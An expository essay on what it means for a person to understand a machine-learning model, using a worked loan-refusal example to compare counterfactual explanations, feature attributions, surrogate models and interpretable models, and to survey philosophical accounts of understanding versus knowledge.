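# What It Means for a Person to Understand a Machine-Learning Model

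## Models, explanations and what there is to understand

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. It produces explanations, such as a sentence, a chart or a simplified copy of a system, which a person receives with the system's output or studies separately. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces the work back to at least the early 1990s. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of some 400 publications, reports that interest spread through the wider research community only from about 2017. The survey defines explainability relative to an audience, because details that make a system's functioning clear to one group of people may not make it clear to another. The success of an explanation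 therefore depends on whether it helps the person who receives it understand the system.

### How a trained model comes about

In machine learning, a model is a function from inputs to outputs. Developers don't write the function's details themselves but use a procedure called training to find them from data. In supervised learning, a common type, they collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as records of past loans that give each borrower's circumstances and whether the borrower repaid. They choose a general form for the function, with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. An optimisation procedure then changes these numbers gradually to bring the function's outputs closer to the recorded answers. Finally, the developers test the function on examples they kept out of training. If the error stays small there too, they have a working model.

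Developers can build a machine-learning model without knowing how it works. A programmer completely determines the predictions of a traditional rule-based program, whereas in machine learning, according to Beisbart and Räz (2022) in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions. Someone who programs a computer to refuse every applicant with four missed payments can state the rule and give a reason for it. But someone who has trained a deep neural network, in which many simple units arranged in layers pass numbers to one another, can produce the data, the training procedure and every weight, and still be unable to tell an applicant what the network responds to. Beisbart and Räz attribute this to the units interacting in such complicated ways that scientists cannot easily match their activity to features people recognise in the data.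 Even small networks have this problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a toy network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and it had 941 weights.

A black box is a system whose outputs a person can observe but whose way of producing them is either hidden from that person or too complex for them to follow. Rudin separates these two cases. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its owner keeps the calculation secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin judges that people could understand it well enough if the company published it. (Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it is not a trained model.) Publishing a deep network would do little to make it understandable, because its own developers can already see all of it and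 still find it too complex to follow.

### A lender and an applicant

Suppose that a lender's model uses three facts about each applicant: income, debt and years in the present job. It computes a score, with all sums in thousands:

score = income − 2 × debt

Applicants with two years or more in their job get the loan at a score of 20 or above. Everyone else needs 40.

Ana has an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year in her job. Her score is 50 − 24 = 26, below the 40 needed for approval, so the lender refuses her. Her letter gives one sentence of explanation: "With an income of 64 you would have been approved." This is true, since 64 − 24 = 40.

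The model is a black box to Ana because she sees only the letter, while the lender's analyst can take in the whole rule at a glance. Real credit models use far more information than this one, but this rule is small enough that anyone can check an explanation of it against the rule itself.

### The main kinds of explanation

Ana's letter is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how an input would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving people these explanations of automated decisions, partly because people can use them without understanding the model's internal logic. In their definition, everything outside the named change stays constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible.

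Changing "as little as possible" requires a way to compare changes in different features. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. Ana could have qualified if her income had been 14 higher, her debt 7 lower, or her time in her job one year longer. If the typical spreads are 15 for income, 5 for debt and two years for job length, these changes have sizes of about 0.93, 1.4 and 0.5, so the letter ought to mention her job. If the lender's other customers have more uniform careers, with a typical spread of one year, the job change has size 1 and the income change becomes the smallest, even though Ana and the lending rule are the same. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make the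 general complaint that competing lenders with different training data may explain similar refusals differently, and that neither lender's scale need reflect how difficult a change would be for the applicant. One remedy, which Wachter and colleagues recommend, is to send several counterfactuals at once.

A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The calculation is easy for a score like the lender's, as Molnar (2025) shows in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a handbook on interpretable machine learning. A feature's attribution is its value times its weight, minus the average of that product over the data. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 55, a debt of 10 and four years in the job, which gives a score of 35. Ana's income puts her 5 points below that and her debt another 4, so her score is 26. Length of employment has an attribution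 of zero because it is not part of the score and affects only the threshold the score must reach.

Attributing the refusal instead of the score gives a different result. The average applicant's file earns a loan. If Ana's three facts are swapped into that file one at a time, in any order, the decision changes only when her single year of employment goes in. This attribution therefore assigns the whole refusal to employment and none of it to income or debt. Both attributions are correct, but they have no feature in common, so a reader of either one would need to know whether it describes the score or the refusal.

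US credit law has long required something looser than either kind. A lender who turns an applicant down must send a notice of the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. The regulation's sample form lists "length of employment" as an acceptable reason, and, as Barocas and colleagues note, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model built to imitate a complex one so that people can study it. The best-known version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME imitates the original model only near one input. It samples inputs close to that one, collects the original model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model with few terms to those predictions. Features with large weights count as important for that case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*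 (2019) points out that the sampling itself introduces uncertainty into the explanation. If every sampled neighbour of Ana had less than two years in the job, a surrogate could reproduce the lender's decisions on all of them with the rule "approve at 40" and leave out employment.

A surrogate can also imitate a model's outputs without being faithful, which usually means matching what drives those outputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. In the data Rudin worked with, both correlate with race, so a surrogate could copy the predictions fairly accurately by using race, which the original never uses explicitly. A defendant who read that surrogate as an account of the original would form the serious and false belief that the original explicitly uses race.

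All the explanations so far are *post hoc*, meaning that someone produces them after training, usually by a separate method. The alternative is a *model simple enough to read directly*. Rudin prints one in full. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The lender's rule is also simple enough that the lender could explain it by printing it. Models quickly become harder to read as they grow, though. Molnar would call a model entirely interpretable only if it is something like a very short decision tree or a linear formula with very few terms.

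For large networks, some researchers pursue a different goal, *an account of internal mechanisms*, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations and representations inside it. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys its unsolved questions. If the lender had used a network, such an account might identify the units that track debt and the place where job length changes the decision. Complete accounts have become a less central goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had shifted its main effort from fully understanding networks towards nearer-term safety work.

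Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns a single output, as Ana's letter does. A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour across all inputs, or on average over a set of them. A complete global description makes the local ones redundant, as Räz (2024) observes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, because whoever has the whole function can work out every counterfactual from it. A local explanation, however, does not determine the global one. Ana's sentence fits the lender's actual rule and a rule that approves everyone with an income of 64 and ignores debt equally well. Lenders with complicated models may still have to give partial explanations, since a person who cannot take in the whole function has to rely on approximations or particular cases.

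### What a person might understand

"Understanding the model" can mean several different things, and an explanation may serve one of them while leaving the others untouched.

| What a person might understand | A question about it in the lender's case |
|---|---|
| One output | Why did the lender refuse Ana? |
| The model's overall behaviour | Which applicants get loans? |
| Its internal workings | By what steps does the program get from an application to a verdict? |
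| Its training | Which past loans, and what procedure, led to a bar of 40 for people new to their jobs? |
| The part of the world it describes | Do people who are new to their jobs repay less often? |

A model's behaviour is easy to confuse with its internal workings. Räz separates the function a model computes, which is the output it gives for each input, from the thing that computes it. Two lenders could give the same verdict on every possible applicant, one using the formula above and the other a network of thousands of weights. A customer who had mastered the formula would know what verdict either lender would give any applicant, but nothing about how the network reaches its verdicts.

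Knowing how a model was trained is separate from knowing how the finished model works. An engineer may have full access to a model and no record of how anyone trained it. A person can also know what sort of patterns a training method picks up without knowing what any particular model has learned, as Molnar points out in *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the handbook. The training could matter a good deal to Ana. Her letter takes the lending rule as given and tells her how she would have to change. Räz objects to treating such contrasts as the only proper form of explanation, because they exclude the question of whether the lender should have used a different model. Technical detail may also be useful to people like Ana. The best explanation of her refusal may draw on the model's insides, even if she isn't curious about them for their own sake.

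Rudin warns that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, which is easily mistaken for how the world works. Ana could learn the lender's rule by heart without finding out whether new employees are worse at repaying. Rudin also reports that a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, a label for the type of machine. Anyone who studied its successes to learn about disease would have learned about hospital equipment instead. Philosophers disagree about whether an opaque model can teach people about its subject. One view, which Beisbart and Räz set out, is that a model nobody understands may sort tumours correctly without adding to anyone's scientific understanding of tumours. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by missing evidence about how the model relates to the thing it models, not by opacity. Where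 that evidence is good, scientists can learn from a model whose workings they know only in part. She argues that it can be good for a network that identifies melanoma.

### Ana's letter and Ben's loan

Ben applies to the same lender. He has an income of 45, a debt of 12 and three years in his job. His score is 45 − 24 = 21, which is lower than Ana's, but the lender approves him because a score of 20 is enough after two years in a job.

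A person who knew only Ana's explanation would have expected Ben to be refused, because Ana had the same debt and a higher income and still needed an income of 64. Yet the letter is correct. It describes what would have happened if Ana's income had been higher and everything else about her had stayed the same, and Ben differs from her in something the letter does not mention. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

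The omission can hurt Ana as well as mislead her about Ben. Barocas and colleagues discuss an almost identical case, in which an applicant does not know that length of employment counted and changes jobs for a higher income. Suppose Ana reads her letter and moves to a job that pays 60. Her score rises to 36, the lender refuses her again, and her two years start over. If she had changed nothing, her 26 would have been enough a year later, provided the lender had not retrained its model in the meantime.

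Ana has a true answer to a question about one output, but it would have led her to predict the next applicant's result wrongly. Whether she understands why the lender refused her, or only knows a fact about an income of 64, depends on what understanding requires beyond true information. The letter gives her enough information to get the loan if her present employer will pay her another 14 thousand a year. But if she is thinking of changing jobs, or wants to challenge the two-year rule, she needs to know that the rule exists.

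## How understanding differs from knowing

In many sentences "know" and "understand" are interchangeable. Someone who understands that a class starts in an hour simply knows that it does. The two words differ in meaning when they are followed by "why" or a noun. A person can hear the right explanation of why some coffee spilled and still not seem to understand it, or know a lot about the New York subway without understanding how it works. Both examples come from Grimm's handbook survey *Understanding*.

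Philosophers disagree about how understanding differs from knowing. Some think it doesn't, because understanding is a kind of knowledge. Others think it also requires a mental act they call grasping, or a set of abilities. The answer matters a lot for Ana, the applicant whose lender told her only that an income of 64 would have got her the loan. The lender can give her knowledge by sending a true and credible letter, but may have to do more to make her understand.

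### Knowing the cause

The oldest account, which goes back to Aristotle, holds that to understand why something is so is to know that it is so because of something else. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* gives the example of someone who understands why their eyes are watering because they know that the onion they are chopping is the cause. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, held this view of understanding as knowledge of causes. In Kareem Khalifa's version, understanding is knowledge of an explanation, and the person must have reached that explanation through a reliable ability to evaluate explanations, much as scientists test a hypothesis against its rivals.

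By Lipton's standard, Ana probably understands why the lender refused her. Her letter is true, she has good reason to believe it, and she can infer from it that the lender refused her because her income fell short of 64. Her income is a cause of the refusal in the ordinary sense that a higher income would have changed the result. Khalifa's standard is harder for her to meet, since she has not compared this explanation with any other. But if Lipton is right, giving people a true explanation is enough for them to understand whenever they have good grounds for believing it. Explainable AI would then have only the technical problem of producing true explanations and the social problem of getting people to trust them.

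### The student who can name the cause

Henk de Regt argues against this account in *Can scientific understanding be reduced to knowledge?* (2022), with an example that Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*. A teacher asks why global warming happens, and a student correctly answers that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has increased. The student can say nothing more about it. The argument runs as follows:

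1. The student knows that global warming happens because carbon dioxide has increased.
2. If understanding why something happens is just knowing its cause, then the student understands why global warming happens.
3. The student does not understand why global warming happens.
4. So understanding why something happens is not just knowing its cause.

According to de Regt, the student doesn't grasp the relation between cause and effect, which takes a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide absorbs some of that radiation and sends part of it back down. Someone who had followed this could work out that methane, which also absorbs infrared, should warm the planet too, but the student has no way to tell whether it does.

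Grimm's coffee example has the same form. You learn from a reliable witness that a woman's knee knocked the table and spilled her coffee. You now know the cause, but you might be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm doesn't claim this is common, but if it is possible at all, knowing the cause differs from understanding why the coffee spilled.

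The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the simple account has to reject one of them. They could deny that the student knows why the planet is warming. Grimm says this about a similar case of Duncan Pritchard's, in which a small child hears from a parent that faulty wiring burned their house down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. This denial seems strained by the standards of ordinary practice. If the child repeated the answer to an insurance investigator, the investigator would learn why the house burned down, and would learn it from someone in a position to pass it on.

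Rejecting the third premise is more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an argument that knowing a cause always brings at least a low degree of understanding. The student has a better grasp of global warming than someone who blames it on the ozone hole. But a defender who says this accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and must then explain how the student could come to understand global warming better while knowing the same cause.

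### Two people who know about the wiring

Ross's *Is Understanding Reducible?* uses a variant of Pritchard's fire example that makes this problem sharper. Two people know that faulty wiring burned a house down. One heard it from an extremely reliable source, and the other, an electrician, worked it out by examining the scene. They know the same cause, but the electrician understands the fire better.

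Paulina Sliwa and Christoph Kelp reply that the electrician simply knows more. Electricians know how wires become faulty and why houses burn, and the other person may not. Likewise, a climatologist knows thousands of facts about the climate, while the student knows one. Sliwa holds that any difference in understanding comes from some difference in what people know. She compares this to physicalism about the mind, the view that any mental difference between two people comes from some physical difference.

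Ross objects to this reply. If understanding consists only of knowledge, then only new knowledge, or better connections within it, can directly improve a person's understanding. Suppose the electrician also believes, correctly, that a mouse had chewed the cable, but only because of a neighbour whose stories are true about half the time. The electrician doesn't know about the mouse, yet the belief fills a gap in the account of the fire and plausibly adds to the electrician's understanding. Ross's example is a historian who understands why the Roman Empire collapsed. That understanding draws on a great many beliefs and assumptions, some inferred and some taken from sources of uneven reliability, and only a very generous theory of knowledge would count them all as known. However, the objection does not affect most of Sliwa's idea, because one could still say that the electrician has more true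 beliefs about the fire, whether or not all of them amount to knowledge.

Another test is to give both people the same information. Suppose the electrician dictates everything relevant to the other person, who memorises and believes it all. If asked whether a different fuse would have prevented the fire, this person may have no answer unless the dictation included it. Alison Hills argues more generally that someone could acquire the extra knowledge and still lack the judgement to form new true beliefs about related matters.

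Kelp's account has a response to this, because it requires knowledge to be well connected. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, this means that a person's beliefs must rest on one another in a way that reflects how the facts explain and support one another. The memoriser's beliefs all rest on the electrician's word, so the memoriser falls short. The response is good, but it concedes that the two people differ in how their beliefs are connected, and not only in how much they know. Someone who gives an explanation controls the sentences in it but not how the recipient organises them.

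Kelp adds that whether someone counts as understanding depends on context, which sets the tasks their knowledge must be good enough for. By that measure, Ana understands enough to ask her present employer for a raise, but not enough to decide whether to change jobs. So on Kelp's account, the lender could help her by telling her more, as long as she can connect what it tells her.

Pritchard has also tried to use luck to separate knowledge from understanding. In one example, a homeowner asks a fire officer what started the fire and is correctly told that it was the wiring. Everyone else at the scene is an impostor in uniform who would have given a false answer. Pritchard judges that the homeowner understands why the house burned down but doesn't know why, because they could so easily have asked an impostor. Morita takes the intuitive appeal of such cases to show that people care much more about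 how someone acquired knowledge than about how someone acquired understanding.

Experiments don't support the contrast, though. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo had people read one of four stories in which Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut, sees it explode and concludes that the hammer caused the explosion. In one story, she is right only because she happened to walk in at the one moment when the blacksmith's timing was off. According to Hannon, participants' ratings of Becky's knowledge did not differ significantly from their ratings of her understanding in any of the stories. And even if Pritchard is right, the argument shows only that a person can understand with less secure evidence than knowledge requires, not what else the student or Ana would need.

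### Grasping how things hang together

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that a person can know many facts separately, but understands only when they grasp the explanatory and other connections between them. Linda Zagzebski describes understanding as a grasp of how parts relate to other parts, and perhaps to a whole, and notes that a map or diagram can convey these relations as well as sentences can. For Grimm, understanding a thing means grasping how its elements depend on one another.

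"Grasping" is a metaphor, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers who rely on it rarely say what it stands for. Michael Strevens uses the notion without analysing it, saying only that grasping a fact is a more intimate acquaintance with it than knowing it. Amber Riaz thinks that grasping why something is so is just one way of knowing why it is so. If she is right, the grasping account is hard to distinguish from Kelp's account of understanding as well-connected knowledge.

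Grimm tries to explain the metaphor of mental "grasping". A hand can grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, or grasp a lever and work it to see what else moves. Grimm suggests that mental grasping is like working the lever. Someone who grasps how a system's parts depend on one another can anticipate whether and how a change in one part would change the others.

For Ana, the system is the lender's rule, and her letter gives her one consequence of it without connecting it to anything else. If the lender also sent her the other two counterfactuals, she would learn that she would have got the loan with a debt of 5, or with one more year in her job. She could accept all three sentences and still not see that income and debt feed into a single score, while job length changes the score she needs. For example, with an income of 57 and a debt of 8.5, which is half of each financial change, her score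 would be 57 − 2 × 8.5 = 40, just enough for the loan. She couldn't work that out from the three sentences without guessing at the structure behind them. If understanding is grasping, an explanation only gives Ana something to work from, and the lender can make it easier or harder for her to grasp the rule but can't grasp it for her.

### Understanding one refusal and understanding the lender's model

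So far Ana has wanted to understand one event. Philosophers call this understanding why, or explanatory understanding, and distinguish it from objectual understanding, which is understanding a whole subject or system. Baumberger illustrates the difference by contrasting someone who understands why the global mean temperature has increased with someone who understands global warming. Similarly, Ana might understand why the lender refused her, while the lender's analyst understands the lending model.

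Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin treat objectual understanding, or understanding a subject, as the central kind, whereas Pritchard and Hills treat understanding why as central. Khalifa argues that objectual understanding adds nothing important. In his view, wherever understanding a subject matters, it consists of understanding why various things in it are so, or can at least be replaced by that without loss.

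Khalifa's claim looks right for a system as small as the lender's rule. If someone can explain why the lender refused Ana, why it approved Ben on a lower score, and why job length makes no difference to anyone who scores 40 or more, it is hard to think what else they would need to learn to understand the model. The claim fits other subjects less well. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people who want to understand chemistry don't generally want to know the cause of chemistry, and it is less obvious that understanding means knowing what depends on what when the subject is mathematics as a whole rather than a single sum.

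Grimm also brings the two kinds closer together, but starts from understanding why something happened. Understanding why the coffee spilled means seeing what made it spill rather than stay in the cup, and that already involves a small system of knee, table and cup. Similarly, a full explanation of why the lender refused Ana includes the bar of 40, and the reason for that bar is a rule that applies to everyone, so she can't understand much about her own case without learning something about the lender's model.

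### Being able to use an explanation

If grasping means being able to anticipate changes, one could drop the metaphor and describe the abilities directly, as Hills does in the most detail. Suppose you learned from your parents that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. You may still be unable to judge a case in which the gift would cost you much more, or the need is less pressing. For Hills, you then know why giving is right without understanding why. Understanding requires what Hills calls cognitive control over the relation between a fact and its reason, which consists of six abilities. Ana gets some of them from her letter.

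| Ability on Hills's list | Ana, with only her letter |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Yes. It is one plain sentence. |
| Explain the fact in her own words | Yes, up to a point: "I didn't earn enough." |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Yes, for her own application. |
| Draw the matching conclusion in a similar case | No. She would expect the lender to refuse Ben. |
| Give the reason when told the fact | Yes, though she would mention only income. |
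| Give the matching reason in a similar case | No. The lender would refuse someone with an income of 80, a debt of 35 and three years in the job, and she could not say why. |

Hills treats all six as necessary but allows that people can have them to different degrees. Ana lacks the two that involve other cases, so by this standard she does not understand why the lender refused her, even though she knows a true explanation.

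Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski have a more compact criterion for understanding something, which is being able to work out what would have happened if things had been different, what would happen if someone changed them, and how to bring about a desired change. Ana's letter gives her the answer to one such question. If the lender printed the whole rule, she could answer all of them with a little subtraction.

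For de Regt, the ability that matters in science is using a theory, for instance to build a simplified model of a complicated phenomenon. Whether a theory is usable depends on the people using it. In the seventeenth century, scientists generally thought that a theory of mechanics was intelligible only if it had bodies act on each other by contact. After Newton's success with gravitation, their successors treated action at a distance as the standard of intelligibility. Similarly, the lender's formula suits an analyst, but an applicant uneasy with formulas might do better with a chart. On this view, nobody can tell whether an explanation will produce understanding without knowing who will read it.

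Páez applies the ability account to machine learning and proposes judging people's understanding of a system by how successfully they use it. Fixing a system, improving it, profiting from it and gaming it all count as signs of understanding. Páez contrasts this with the view of Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations as "a means to help a data-subject act rather than merely understand". If understanding is the ability to act well on information, then helping people act also gives them some understanding, limited to the situations in which they can act well. For Ana, that is only the case in which her debt and job stay the same.

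### Whether the abilities are the understanding or only evidence of it

Everyone in this debate agrees that people who understand something can usually do things that others can't. They disagree about whether understanding consists of these abilities or whether the abilities are only a sign of it.

Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists already need them for the ordinary work of testing explanations. Emily Sullivan argues that even simple knowledge takes ability. To know that a traffic light is red, you have to be someone who would have got the colour right if it had been green. If both are right, the need for abilities can't distinguish understanding from knowledge.

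Kelp objects more directly by imagining a being that knows everything but is completely passive, and never draws an inference or makes a prediction. The being seems to understand everything, he argues, so understanding can't consist in manipulating ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on behalf of the ability theorists that they never accepted that knowing everything brings understanding. They also have a simpler answer: people keep abilities they aren't using. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano, and if the passive being could answer a what-if question when asked, it has the relevant ability too.

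A person can also answer correctly without understanding. Suppose the lender puts up a web page that returns a verdict for any income, debt and job length. Ana can now correctly answer every what-if question about the lender's decisions, but she understands the rule no better than before. If correct answers were enough, anyone with unlimited access to a black box would understand it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can reply that Ana is looking up the answers, whereas their account requires her to infer them. That seems right, but then her ability has to come from a representation in her head of how income, debt and job length combine. This leaves open whether her understanding is that representation or her skill in using it.

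The two views differ over how to interpret a mistake. Suppose Ana has read the whole rule, can explain why it has two bars, and still gets Ben's case wrong because she subtracts badly. If understanding consists of the abilities, she lacks part of it, but if they are only evidence of understanding, she may understand the rule fully and have made an arithmetic mistake. Treating the abilities as evidence is safer when testing whether an explanation has worked. Correct answers about new cases are then strong evidence of understanding, provided the person could not have looked them up, and a wrong answer calls for a second question to find out where the reasoning went wrong.

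### Whether one person can hand understanding to another

The classicist Myles Burnyeat observed that telling people things doesn't pass on understanding the way it passes on knowledge. If you tell a friend that the next train leaves at 4:15, your friend knows it too. But a teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works can't be sure the students will understand it. Hills thinks this is because understanding is an ability, and people can't usually acquire an ability by being told about it. Zagzebski thinks each person has to grasp it for themselves.

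In some cases, however, a person can easily gain understanding by being told something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic". The listener understands at once, from even fewer words than de Regt's student can produce. The listener already knows how traffic delays people and can work out without help that leaving earlier might have avoided the delay, whereas the student has no such background knowledge about the atmosphere. Defenders of the view that people can pass on understanding by telling therefore add that the recipient must already have the right concepts.

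Suppose the lender sends a new letter containing the whole rule to Ana and to another applicant in the same position. Both read it and believe it. Ana checks her own score, sees that waiting a year would be enough, and decides to stay in her job. The other applicant now knows exactly what Ana knows, but has never had to work with a formula and puts the letter in a drawer. Lipton would have to say that both understand why the lender refused them, while Hills, de Regt, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say that only Ana does. The lender could tell the two applicants apart by describing Ben to each of them and asking whether he got the loan, but not by rereading its letter.

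## Whether a complete description of a network explains it

The lender could send both applicants its whole rule because the rule fits into a few sentences. Suppose the lender replaces the rule with a deep network. When Ana asks why the network refused her, the lender prints out every weight, every connection and the numbers from her application. Philosophers disagree about whether this complete description explains the refusal.

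Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a complete description of a network does explain it. They are responding to the common belief that systems become less explainable as they become more accurate, because hard problems call for complex systems. They hold that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the thing it explains less explainable. The added complexity can make the explanation harder to understand, but they regard that as a separate problem.

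### Explaining by deducing

Their argument begins with the deductive model of explanation, which is mainly the work of the philosopher Carl Hempel. ("Model" here means a pattern for explanations, not a trained function.) Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, describes it as deducing the thing to be explained from general laws together with information about particular facts. The premises must be true, and the deduction must need at least one of the laws. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a table:

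1. Magnets attract all ferrous metals.
2. The bearing is made of a ferrous metal, and someone has brought a magnet close to it.
3. So the bearing moves towards the magnet.

Someone could make this argument much more complicated by replacing the first premise with detailed laws of magnetic force and motion, and adding the bearing's starting distance and the friction of the table. The conclusion would still follow. In general, if several laws together entail a simpler law, whatever follows from the simpler law and some facts also follows from the several laws and the same facts. A valid argument doesn't become invalid by being long, so on this model an argument can be an explanation however long it is.

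Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use its grades matched the experts' 90% of the time. To explain why it graded one scan as "dense", a person would list the weights, connections and numbers that encode the scan, state the rule that the network picks the most probable category, and do the calculation.

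The lender's rule can also run on a network, with only two units:

- Unit A gives 1 if years in the job − 2 is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.
- Unit B gives income − 2 × debt + 20 × A − 40. The lender approves the loan if the result is zero or more.

For Ana, A is 0 and B is 50 − 24 + 0 − 40 = −14, so the lender refuses her. For Ben, A is 1 and B is 45 − 24 + 20 − 40 = 1, so it approves him. The complete description of this network has six numbers, counting the constants, while that of a network with the mammogram grader's design has more than 11 million. If the short calculation explains Ana's refusal, then according to Erasmus and colleagues, the long one explains the scan's grade.

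### Explaining something and making the explanation understandable

Erasmus and colleagues hold that to understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and also some further relation to that explanation, such as grasping it. On their view, being able to explain something is necessary for understanding it but not enough, and people who are learning can often explain things they don't yet understand.

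"What is Interpretability?" defines interpretation as the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. It classifies interpretations by three distinctions, so a single interpretation can be, for example, partial, local and approximative.

| Kind of interpretation | How the new explanation relates to the old one | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | It explains the same outcome from different premises or by a different deduction. | Ana's refusal follows from the printed rule instead of the two units. |
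| Total | The premises, the deduction and the outcome all change. | "A is 0" becomes "she is new to her job", and "B is −14" becomes "the lender refuses her". |
| Local | It covers only some of the outcomes. | "Applicants with under two years in their job need a score of 40." |
| Global | It covers all of them. | The whole printed rule. |
| Approximative | It gives similar outputs. | "Approve at 20", which is wrong only for people new to their jobs who score at least 20 but less than 40. |
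| Isomorphic | It gives the same outputs in another form. | The printed rule in place of the two units. |

An isomorphic interpretation can help because a person may understand one form of a model but not an equivalent one, just as they may understand a sentence in English but not its translation. For large networks, however, the equivalent forms may be no easier to understand. A decision tree can imitate a network to any desired accuracy, but Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that the trees for useful networks tend to be very large. A smaller tree is easier to read but less accurate, which raises the separate question of whether a partly false explanation can give understanding.

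### Whether a list of weights is a law

Páez denies that the printout meets Hempel's standard. Hempel required laws to be general, and said that "a finite conjunction of singular sentences" doesn't qualify. A list of weight values is such a conjunction. It describes one artefact built for one purpose, and Páez concludes that a trained model has nothing general in it.

This is right about the list but not about the function the weights define, which gives an output for every possible input, including applicants nobody has met yet. Earlier in the same chapter, Páez compares models to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The function also supports what-if claims, which Hempel accepted as a mark of laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*. Even if the lender has refused everyone in its waiting room,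 this gives no reason to think it would have refused someone else who had walked in, whereas the lender's function determines what would have happened to that person. Still, the function concerns one lender's system, so it isn't a law of nature in Hempel's sense.

The explanation may not need a law of nature. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* treats networks as mathematical objects whose outputs depend on their inputs and parameters. Explanations can show this dependence. For example, with an income of 64, Ana's result would have been 0 instead of −14, and the lender would have approved her. The same answer holds for the lender's actual computer if the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

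Erasmus and colleagues also claim that networks fit accounts of explanation that appeal to causal processes or mechanisms. Páez has a stronger case here, because the "signals" between units are numbers, not physical things. Buijsman agrees that, strictly speaking, the network itself contains no causes, unlike the chips that run it.

Páez's objection therefore undermines the claim that the weights are laws, but not the deduction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that a record of every step a network takes on an input is a formal proof that the input produces the network's output. They call this record the "straightforward explanation" and say it is always available but usually not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

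Some questions need information that the printout doesn't contain. Buijsman gives the example of facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data mostly showed people with light skin. More representative data reduced the gap considerably. Explaining this fault required knowing about the data as well as the weights.

### Whether anyone can connect the inputs to the weights

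Páez also argues that even if people could see all the weights, they couldn't make sense of them in terms of the original input features. In a nonlinear system, the effect of changing one input can depend on all the others, whereas in a linear system each input has the same effect whatever the others are, as income and debt do in the lender's score.

Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a network incomprehensible, though. The lender's two units are nonlinear, so the effect of another year in a job can depend on income. One more year would get Ana the loan, but it would make no difference to someone with the same debt and an income of 30, whose score is only 6. This is easy to follow because the network has only one interaction. The mammogram grader has a vast number of them spread over 18 layers, which is the difficulty Beisbart and Räz described for deep networks in general.

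This is a good reason to think nobody can understand the scan's grade by studying the weights. But the weights still entail the grade, because the calculation gives the same result whether or not anyone knows what each number stands for. Erasmus and colleagues can therefore accept the whole objection as a point about understanding.

Research on internal mechanisms may remove this obstacle, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it can do so only if networks don't depend heavily on concepts that humans could never learn. They conjecture that networks meet this condition but offer no argument for it.

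### Reading the weights and following them

Páez claims that nobody can check whether a description of a network is true, because people have "no direct access to the hidden layers". If this were right, nobody could show that the printout meets Hempel's requirement of true premises.

Anyone who has a network's files can inspect all of its layers, including the "hidden" ones, which are the layers between the input and the output. The computer has to read their weights to produce any output, and a developer can print the weights, change one and run the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe researchers' observations of networks as exact and their experiments as perfectly reproducible, advantages that natural scientists rarely have.

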